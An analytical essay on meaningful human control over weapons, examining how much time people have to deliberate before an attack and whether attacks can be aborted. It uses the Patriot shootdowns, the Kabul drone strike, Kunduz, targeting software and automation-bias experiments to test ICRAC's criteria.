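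The air-warfare officer might not meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard, which rules out "blind trust" in others. Crist issued him a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe objected that the officer's conduct was not culpable, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the letter withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The three men had the tapes but still disagreed about how much checking to expect of an officer in combat.

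A standard based on control over effects would have done little to prevent the Vincennes disaster if it only limited a weapon's area and operating time, because the missiles struck the plane the crew had chosen, at about the place and time they expected. The ICRC's demand that users know what else could fit a weapon's target profile is more relevant. The crew first labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy", a description that fitted an airliner just as well as a fighter, and the region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week.

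## How long people have to decide, and whether more time helps

ICRAC's demand for "sufficient time for deliberation" is easier to meet than its demand for "full" awareness, but ICRAC doesn't specify how much time is sufficient. In ordinary warfare, the time available to decide ranges from weeks to a fraction of a second.

Delays in receiving information and sending orders reduce the time people have to decide. Boardman and McNeish treat time as one dimension of control, and ask whether a system gives its user long enough to process information, decide and still change what the system does. Suppose a target will stay within reach for ten minutes. If the video takes one minute to reach the commander and the order takes two minutes to reach the crew, the commander has seven minutes to deliberate.

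### From weeks to fractions of a second

Lawyers, staff officers and a commander can have days to examine a plan to attack a bridge or a headquarters. The pilot who drops the bomb may have only seconds over the target, but by then mainly has to judge whether anything has changed. If the staff's deliberation counts, such a strike easily meets ICRAC's condition.

A soldier who enters a room and sees a man raise his arm has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. Nobody can weigh necessity and incidental harm in that time, and the law requires only what is feasible. The soldier relies on training and on rules of engagement that other people had time to think through. If ICRAC's condition applied to every rifle shot, it would rule out most close combat.

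van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, describe a chain of 24 stages that runs from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. They conclude that no single person makes the moral decision. That is true, but it would be a mistake to add up all the time that everyone in the chain has spent. A minister who debated the war for a month did not spend that month on the man in the room. For ICRAC's purpose, the relevant time is the time somebody spent on this target, or on a rule precise enough to settle what to do about it.

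### A missile 25 km away

ICRAC's condition is hardest to meet in missile defence, because the attacker controls the timing. A ship's radar can't detect a sea-skimming missile until the missile comes over the horizon. The maximum detection range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 3 m, that is about 25 km.

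At 306 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers 25 km in 82 seconds. At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes 29 seconds. The crew cannot use all of that time to decide, because their interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Suppose the interceptor averages 600 m/s, the crew must destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, and the radar takes 5 seconds to establish a track. Suppose also that the crew would need 3 seconds to see whether a first shot had missed before firing a second.

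| | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First detection to impact | 82 s | 29 s |
| First detection until it is 5 km away | 65 s | 24 s |
| First detection to the latest possible launch | 57 s | 15 s |
| Time to decide, after tracking | 52 s | 10 s |
| Time to decide, keeping a second shot in reserve | 35 s | None |

A trained officer facing the slower missile could check two or three things and ask a colleague a question, but with the faster one the officer has 10 seconds and a single chance. A crew that waited for a fuller discussion would lose the ship, and Singapore has raised this kind of objection about air defence. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) likewise explain in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that many countries' defensive systems have supervised automatic modes because people could not respond fast enough to attacks with so little warning.

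The 25 km distance can be extended. An aircraft that spotted the missile 100 km from the ship would give the crew 327 seconds before impact at the lower speed and 118 at the higher. Navies can therefore give crews more time by placing sensors better, if the data reaches the ship quickly. More warning would also help with the harder part of the decision, judging whether the object on the screen is a missile.

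### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries got that question wrong twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Sharkey wrongly dates the shootdowns to 2004, as does Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which Sharkey's paper cites for other evidence.

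The first shootdown killed both crew members of a British Tornado early on 23 March 2003, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal because its identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

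The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution, but the two figures may measure different parts of the process. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, even if the crew had done nothing with it. But the crew could not have known this, and if the Tornado had really been an anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them.

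The crew also lacked information that more time might not have given them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.

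The second shootdown killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004). By then commanders had tried to give themselves more time, as John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the army's review of human factors in the shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a "second look" before anything fired. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, making a launcher ready allowed it to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

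There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The standby procedure had created time to deliberate, but one misunderstood order ended it before anyone did.

An earlier analysis for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traces the errors to problems that began long before the last minute. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the army did not address it in training. Crews practised rote drills in a culture that emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Inexperienced people often held key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since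 they largely did what the army had taught them.

The army therefore had years to think about a decision that its crews would have to make in a minute. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence. A warrant officer who later investigated the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Trusting the computer was a poor rule in this war because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two fatal mistakes amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. So even though the system almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, an operator could not safely assume that a missile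 on the screen was real.

The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. But more human control can weaken the defence against missiles. After the second shootdown, the air force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the new rule in effect put Patriot out of action. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

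Hawley also doubts that people can supervise such a system well even when the rules put them in charge. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the army's review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, although nobody involved had to decide within a minute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reported that a strike cell in Qatar had built up assumptions over eight hours. The cell was looking for the next attacker after an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 Americans three days before the strike.

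CBS News reported that intelligence suggested someone in a Toyota Corolla was planning an attack. The strike cell followed a man named Ahmadi, who turned out to be an aid worker. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, investigated for 45 days and interviewed 29 people. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication failures.

In The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*, Said explains how the suspicion grew. Observers saw Ahmadi with a computer bag similar to the one the airport bomber had used. Once they thought of him as suspicious, Said explained, "every activity they take thereafter you start seeing it through that lens".

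A calculation with invented numbers shows how extra hours can make this worse. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the driver is an attacker, and that once an hour he does something ordinary, such as loading the car, which an innocent driver is just as likely to do. After eight hours the chance should still be 1 percent. But if the observers wrongly treat each act as three times more likely to come from an attacker, the odds they assign start at 1 to 99 and triple every hour. After eight hours they are more than 98 percent sure that he is an attacker.

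Said did think that time mattered. He told reporters that he had the luxury of reviewing the data over weeks, while the strike cell had to absorb it and decide within hours, as Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported. But he also had the advantages of knowing that Ahmadi was innocent, having no airport to protect, and coming from outside the planners' chain of command.

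Said also found that a child was visible near the car two minutes before the launch, though officials had initially said they had not thought any women or children were at risk. Two minutes is twice as long as the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. It would have been enough time to call off the launch if someone had noticed the child and the people in charge had still been willing to change their minds.

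Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The Intercept (2021) was more critical, describing the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin". On either view, Kabul shows that waiting a long time is not the same as deliberating. ICRAC's condition would need to require someone to use the time to look for evidence against the attack. An army could give that job to a person who had no part in building the case for the attack.

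### What the experiments measured

The cases cannot show how often people accept bad advice from a computer, or whether they would do so less often if they had more time. Experiments provide better evidence on the first question than on the second.

The oldest relevant weapons experiment dates from the early 2000s, when the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 engineering students on a paper sketch of the control screen. Each student had to choose which missile to send to a new target, once unaided and once with symbols that ranked three candidate missiles by suitability. For half the students, the scenario included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

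Students decided significantly faster with the computer's ranking, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly (p = .222). Those who got a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those who got a correct one (p = .024). Because of this result, Cummings and Guerlain dropped recommendations from the next version of the screen, which would list the available missiles and leave the choice to the operator.

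Sharkey uses the Tomahawk research to argue against letting a program pick a target for a person to approve. But in the experiment that Cummings and Guerlain describe, the computer ranked several options and the students chose among them, which is closer to the arrangement Sharkey would conditionally accept. The students were also choosing between missiles and did not have to judge whether the target was lawful, the question ICRAC wants people to deliberate about.

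Other early research found much stronger effects. Cummings describes an experiment in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task, and 39 out of 40 followed wrong instructions from the computer even though they could have checked them. In a later study, participants made fewer such errors when they had to justify their performance. This suggests that making officers explain their decisions could help even when they can't have more time.

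An imperfect computer aid can still improve people's decisions. In an experiment described in *Automation*, people with an aid responded correctly 88.67 percent of the time, compared with 83.68 percent for people without one. The aid was about 88 percent reliable, so its users were about as accurate as the aid itself, which is a poor result if they are there to catch its mistakes.

These studies used simple displays and predate modern AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The task resembled deciding whether to shoot, but participants did not fire any weapons.

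They changed it 23 percent of the time. Among people advised by an AI, those with the least background in AI switched in about 20 percent of cases, those with a moderate amount in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

Participants switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The shorter time limit may not explain this, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Participants also had little skill for time pressure to reduce. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and only two possible answers, they averaged 2.65 correct out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

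Soldiers might do better than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were roughly 8 and 18 percent.

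Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public, though the statistical model adjusted for this.

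Both groups seemed to ignore good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials it is based on matches the total number of easier-round trials in which an AI gave advice. It therefore seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

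Rejecting a correct warning can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, and write that the ship's computers had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The official investigation supports only the narrower claim that they showed its altitude correctly. Either way, officers taught only to doubt computers would be unprepared for cases in which the computer is right.

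None of these experiments gave people the same task with ten seconds, ten minutes and an hour, so they do not show how much time is "sufficient". They do suggest that training, practice and having to explain one's decisions affect how people treat a computer's advice. Better software may not reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

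### Lists of targets waiting for approval

Time pressure is different when software recommends targets, because commanders usually decide how fast to go through the list of buildings or people to attack, whereas a crew facing a missile 25 km away can't choose the pace.

The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person the program marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

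Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on a December 2024 Washington Post article, they suggest in a footnote that officers' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The reports come from anonymous officers and a magazine, while the evidence against them is a military statement and the Post article. Israel did use software to recommend targets, but the claim that reviews took 20 seconds remains an allegation.

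If the allegation is true, the reviewers had what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal" control, in which a person is present mostly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a voice or a face is male, but it is not enough to examine why a program classified the man as a fighter, who lives with him and whether he is at home. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviews may have taken longer, but the commanders' threshold would still have determined how many civilians ended up on the list.

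The time per target also depends on how many people do the checking. At 20 seconds each, one analyst can check 1,000 names in under six hours. At an hour each, the same list takes 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 analysts. An army that can afford the software and the bombs can probably afford the analysts. It may not want to wait, since some targets move, but for many targets it could give analysts more time and chooses not to.

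The Iran war raises the same question about the United States. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting from March 2026, write that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively to speed up targeting. The system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before the Iran war, a unit of about 20 people using Maven had already matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

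These figures measure how fast the information arrived, not how long anyone thought about it. A commander who gets a file two hours earlier could use the time to study it or to approve more strikes. The number of targets suggests that American forces used at least some of the saved time for more strikes, but it does not show how long a person spent on each. The school strike at Minab is also inconclusive, since press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry attribute it to outdated intelligence as well as excessive trust in AI.

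The reduction in staff may matter as much as the speed. Some of the 2,000 people in the older cell were presumably doing work that a computer does better, such as copying coordinates between systems. But each person who handled a target might also have noticed something wrong with it.

### Deliberating before activation

When an attack leaves no time to deliberate, people can try to do it beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO call this "prior control", as opposed to "realtime control", which people exercise as the moral problem arises. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. With realtime control, they may have too little time to think about the information, if it reaches them. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping realtime control for late adjustments.

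How far people can rely on deciding in advance depends on what the decision leaves open. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo only carries out a decision people made at launch. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, or an uncrewed vessel instructed to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. Whoever wrote the vessel's instructions may have deliberated for a month, but the software still determines what counts as a threat.

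People can make most of the decision to fire at a sea-skimming missile in advance, because hardly anything civilian flies 3 m above the water at 850 m/s towards a warship. Officers can decide days earlier that the crew may fire at such an object, route friendly aircraft away from the ship, and specify who may switch on the automatic mode. The crew can then use their 10 seconds to check for one or two reasons not to fire that were chosen beforehand. Boardman and McNeish accept that prior control may be the only feasible kind for defences that must react this fast, provided people have thought through the moral, ethical and legal contingencies.

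The Patriot batteries in Iraq relied heavily on prior control, but that control was poor. The criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were set in advance and not adapted to Iraq or to a sky full of coalition aircraft. Better preparation might have saved the Tornado even if the crew that shot it down had no more time to decide. Officers could have narrowed the criteria, loaded the missing code and planned a return route that took account of the batteries' positions.

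Deliberating in advance works less well for a weapon that searches for targets on land. A commander can foresee that a bus might stop beside a tank and instruct the weapon not to fire if one does, but this helps only if the weapon can recognise a bus. The instruction also depends on the weapon meeting the kind of situation the commander had in mind, so someone has to reconsider it when the front moves or refugees start using the road.

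Some questions can't be answered until a particular person comes into view. Planning on 28 August could not have established whether Ahmadi, the man in the Corolla the next day, was an attacker or an aid worker. The strike cell could have agreed beforehand on how much evidence it would need and who would argue against the strike, but someone still had to judge what Ahmadi was while watching him.

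## Whether an attack can be called off after launch

People may learn something after launch that makes the attack wrong, however carefully they deliberated beforehand. ICRAC therefore also demands "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". Aborting stops a weapon already on its way, while suspending holds back the next shot. Gunners have always been able to suspend a bombardment, but they cannot abort a shell in flight.

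### What people can still do after launch

| After launch, a person can | Examples | What the person still cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Bullets, shells, unguided bombs, the Harpy | The strike |
| Steer the weapon aside | Laser-guided bombs | An impact somewhere else |
| Redirect it or wave it off by data link | Recent Tomahawks, the Harop | A strike after the link fails |
| Switch the system off | Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns | Damage from rounds already in the air |
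| Wait for it to expire | Mines that deactivate themselves | Any explosion before the expiry date |

Militaries have long aimed weapons narrowly when they couldn't recall them after launch. Scharre and Horowitz describe the German Zaunkönig, an early homing torpedo from the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew couldn't call it back, but they fired it only at a ship they had already found. Similarly, fighter pilots using missiles that lock on in flight time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

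Like an artillery shell, the Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts for radars, cannot be recalled after launch, but its user does not aim it at a particular radar. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, advertises it as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". An artillery crew loses control of a shell for perhaps a minute, while a Harpy's user loses control for as long as it circles and does not know what it will hit.

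A laser-guided bomb flies towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft or soldiers on the ground shine on the target. Whoever controls the laser can move the spot, and the bomb will follow as far as its remaining height and speed allow. The bomb still has to land somewhere, so this helps only if an empty field or a wood is within reach.

Data links let operators change or call off some attacks after launch. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has one that lets operators give it a new target in flight, according to Scharre and Horowitz, who cite the US Navy. In *HAROP* (2025), IAI says that a remote "human-in-the-loop" supervises this relative of the Harpy and that operators can abort its attack. IAI also sells a 50 kg munition that customers can use either with a person in the loop or fully autonomously. It has an "abort and re-attack capability" and can stay in the air for at least 80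 minutes. The same airframe can therefore belong in the first or the third row of the table, depending on how its user sets it, and an inspector could not tell which from the hardware alone.

People who run defensive guns and missile batteries can usually switch them off. Scharre and Horowitz note that because these operators are on the same ship or base as the weapon, they can physically override it even if its software fails or an enemy hacks it. They may have too little time to prevent the first wrong shot, but they can prevent further ones, so in ICRAC's terms they can suspend an attack more reliably than they can abort it.

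Expiry is the weakest of these controls. The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs flat, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These limits protect a farmer who returns the following year, but the mines can still injure someone who crosses the field on the tenth day.

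The Pentagon requires a weapon to stop or ask for input when it cannot complete an engagement as intended. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine performs. They count the request for input as direct control. But the operator is consulted only if the weapon detects a problem, and a weapon that has mistaken a school bus for an armoured vehicle would not detect one.

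### The time an abort takes

An abort is usable only if the time left before impact is longer than the time people and equipment need to carry it out:

time left > time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to respond

The last item is the weapon's own response. It has to receive the command and still have enough height and speed to turn away.

Suppose an operator is watching a loitering munition dive at a lorry when a group of children comes round the corner. The operator takes 5 seconds to notice them and 5 to decide to abort. The command takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the munition takes 3 to pull out of its dive, making 15 seconds in total. If the final approach lasts 20 seconds and the children appear as it begins, the operator can save them with 5 seconds to spare. If the approach lasts 10 seconds, the munition hits the lorry at about the moment the operator decides.

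Even the 20-second approach gives less protection than it seems to. The operator can call off the attack only if the children appear in the first 5 seconds, because after that fewer than 15 remain. In the last 15 seconds, a pedestrian can walk about 20 metres and a bus at 50 km/h can travel about 200. The operator therefore has to look well beyond the lorry for anyone who could reach it before impact.

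IAI, which makes the Mini Harpy, said that it designed the munition to give operators "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage", Janes reported. The electronics may allow that, but with the times above, a person's control ends 15 seconds before impact.

Designers can reduce the time an abort command takes to reach the weapon and the time the weapon takes to respond, and commanders can speed up the decision by letting the operator abort without asking permission. On most firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a cease-fire, while only certain people may order the shooting to start. The same rule would suit a weapon with a communications link. Operators will also hesitate less if a mistaken abort does little harm. Waving off a munition that can climb and attack again delays the attack by a few minutes, whereas a diverted bomb can't be used again. A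 crew that mistakenly aborts its defense against an incoming missile could lose the ship.

A Tomahawk that flies for an hour leaves ample time to decide to abort, transmit the order and have the missile respond, but its controllers may have no live picture of the target and so may not notice a problem. At Minab, a working link to the missile would have helped only if someone had discovered during the flight that the building was a school.

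### Thirty minutes at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). An AC-130U circles over its target and fires guns from its side, so the crew could have stopped the attack at any moment by not firing again. United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) explains in detail why they kept firing.

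The crew were supposed to support an Afghan raid on a compound about 400 metres from the hospital. The aircraft had moved away to avoid a threat from the ground and its sensors had become less accurate, so the coordinates led the crew to the middle of a field. They looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital. When the aircraft was overhead again, a crew member re-entered the coordinates and saw the correct compound. The crew asked for a description of the target. The controller on the ground, who could see neither place, described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. That fitted the hospital well enough, and the crew went back to it.

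The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing, far longer than most crews get. One crew member complained that the controller was "being very vague". The hospital was on the military's list of protected sites, and MSF had sent its location to several headquarters in the preceding days. But the crew had taken off early without their usual briefing materials and had no ready access to the list, and one of the aircraft's communications systems had failed on the way. Just before the first shot, they radioed their target's coordinates to a headquarters, but nobody there acknowledged the message or read the numbers back.

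The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. At 2:19, MSF's representative in the country telephoned a special operations headquarters to say that an airstrike was hitting the hospital, and staff there began checking. In the gunship's recording, someone whose name the military has blacked out asked whether the fire was having any effect on "the Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The answer was "that's a negative", since all the effects were in and around "the T-shaped building". The T-shaped building was the trauma centre. The answer was truthful but gave false reassurance, because the person asking had assumed that the hospital and the target were different places.

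At 2:33, an officer who had telephoned MSF again to confirm the location returned to the operations room and said, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." According to the investigators' timeline, this headquarters never called "check fire" or "cease fire". It contacted the ground commander instead, and the controller with him radioed the aircraft. The gunship fired its last round at the hospital at 2:37, a minute before the controller's message.

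The warning took 11 minutes to reach the military. Staff took another 14 to understand it, and it took 5 more to reach the crew. These delays total 30 minutes, about as long as the crew took to fire all 211 rounds. If the crew fired at a steady rate, about 125 rounds came after MSF's first call, including roughly 28 after the officer's announcement at 2:33.

The order to stop did prevent one shot at the target. A round was stuck in an overheated gun, and the controller at first allowed the crew to fire it at the same target. He then called "cease fire", and the crew fired it into an open field instead.

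The full report shows that the firing had already ended when, according to CENTCOM's public *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the ground commander realised what was happening and "halted the strike at approximately 2:38 a.m." The summary makes the end of the attack sound more like a successful abort than it was. MSF disputes the length of the attack, saying it lasted more than an hour (Red River Radio, 2016). The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded, while MSF (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14 of its own staff. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not consider the attack a war crime because the errors were unintentional.

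The Kunduz attack satisfied a literal reading of ICRAC's demand for a means of stopping the attack. The crew were able to stop firing, and a radio message eventually reached them. But the people who knew the building was a hospital had no quick way to reach the people shooting at it. A more useful rule would require armies to test how quickly such a warning gets through. In an exercise, a charity's representative could telephone headquarters with a warning, and the army could measure how long the firing takes to stop.

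### What a data link costs

A link that lets people stop a weapon also gives the enemy something to attack. The simplest method is jamming, which drowns the signal in noise. An enemy may also trace an operator's transmissions and shell the place they come from. The most damaging attack would be to forge the abort command, which could turn away a whole salvo. Encryption makes forgery difficult, but it does not stop jamming.

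Buyers need to be clear about which kind of jamming a weapon resists. IAI advertises that the Harop is immune to satellite navigation jamming, which protects the weapon's navigation but doesn't by itself protect the operator's ability to call off an attack.

The war in Ukraine has made this problem pressing. Both armies jam the radio links of small attack drones, and a pilot is most likely to lose the video feed near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low behind trees and buildings. Manufacturers have responded with software that takes over the final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the drone is still some distance away, and the drone tracks the vehicle and flies into it even if the link fails.

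Such a drone is closer to a fire-and-forget missile than to an autonomous weapon, because a person has still chosen the vehicle. But the pilot may lose the power to abort much earlier. If a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody can control it for the last 18 seconds. In that time a car at 50 km/h can travel 250 metres. If the software can also look for a different vehicle once the first has disappeared, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon when jamming cuts the link.

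Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect and which lets the pilot watch and steer until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Still, its wide use shows that armies can sometimes keep a weapon working under jamming without giving up human control.

Armies can also decide in advance what a weapon does when its link fails. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, if semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft lost communications, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. That rule preserves the human choice of target but not the power to abort, since a weapon may still finish an attack that its operator now wants to stop.

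### Whether the law requires a means of stopping

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains a duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty requires states to buy weapons that people can stop, or only requires people to stop a weapon when they can.

At Bruun and colleagues' 2022 workshop, some experts held that developers must preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack, because a duty to cancel would mean little if states could build weapons that made cancelling impossible. Others regarded a fail-safe as simply a feature of the weapon, which a commander should consider when choosing a weapon. In their view, an autonomous weapon that nobody can interrupt is not unlawful in itself, and an army may use it in some limited circumstances.

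Governments also disagree. Some infer from the duty to cancel an attack that a person must be involved in real time while force is applied. Germany has argued that the law does not require people to "exercise physical control at all times", provided they have sufficient assurance that the weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully. It added that a weapon may deactivate itself where necessary.

The narrower reading of Article 57 fits the history of warfare better. If the article required every weapon to allow an attack to be called off after launch, it would have outlawed most of the weapons that its drafters' own armies used, including their artillery.

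But artillery is a limited precedent for autonomous weapons. A crew that cannot recall a shell can still hold back the next one, so it can comply with the duty to suspend an attack between shots. A weapon that searches an area for an hour and may strike several times is more like a whole bombardment than a single shell. If nobody can interrupt it, its user loses the power to suspend the attack, which gunners have always had, as well as the power to abort.

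Under the narrower reading, an army could also escape the duty by buying cheaper weapons that have no camera or link. The duty applies only once a problem "becomes apparent", and little becomes apparent to the users of such weapons. Other parts of the law limit this. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Bruun and colleagues quote, an attacker who cannot see the target should use "even greater caution". The ICRC also argues that the law may require an army to use an interruptible weapon if it has one. The argument for requiring an abort is therefore stronger when it rests on the choice of weapon than on the duty to cancel alone.

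The disagreement over when an attack begins also affects the duty to cancel it. The United States has said that activating a weapon might not by itself constitute an "attack". If so, a munition could circle for an hour before there was any attack to cancel, although the general duty to take constant care of civilians would still apply. If the attack begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues believe, the duty to cancel covers the entire search.

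Germany's suggestion that a weapon could stop itself is sensible for problems engineers can foresee, such as a failed sensor or a target outside the permitted area, but less convincing for problems they cannot. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a weapon programmed not to fire when it detects a white flag. Even if that worked, the weapon would lack a person's ability to adapt to circumstances nobody had programmed it for, or to show mercy when the law does not demand it.

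### When the weapon settles which object is struck

A pilot who fires at a particular lorry has already looked at it and decided that it is a lawful target, so the power to abort lets the pilot reconsider if something changes. When a weapon searches for lorries and selects one after launch, its user has not looked at that lorry before firing. The chance to abort is therefore the first chance for anyone to judge whether it is a lawful target.

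The power to abort also guards against malfunctions. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay published by the European Society of International Law, says human control should act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming a direct attack on protected people or objects. A homing missile aimed at a known ship will often just miss if it malfunctions. But if the recognition software in a weapon that searches for its targets is wrong, the weapon may hit an ambulance accurately even though everything else works perfectly.

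Boulanin and colleagues point out that a veto requires both a mechanism and enough time to use it. That time is harder to provide here than it was for the pilot. Five seconds may be enough to notice children running towards a lorry the operator has been watching, but it is not enough to work out whose lorry it is and what it carries. Sharkey's objection to short vetoes is therefore stronger in this case.

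Designers could provide more time by making the weapon show its operator the object it has picked and circle for a minute before diving. If the dive takes 20 seconds, the operator would then have 80 seconds in total. Aborting would take 15 of them, leaving 65 to examine the target more closely. The delay would be impractical against an incoming missile but feasible against a parked vehicle or a radar.

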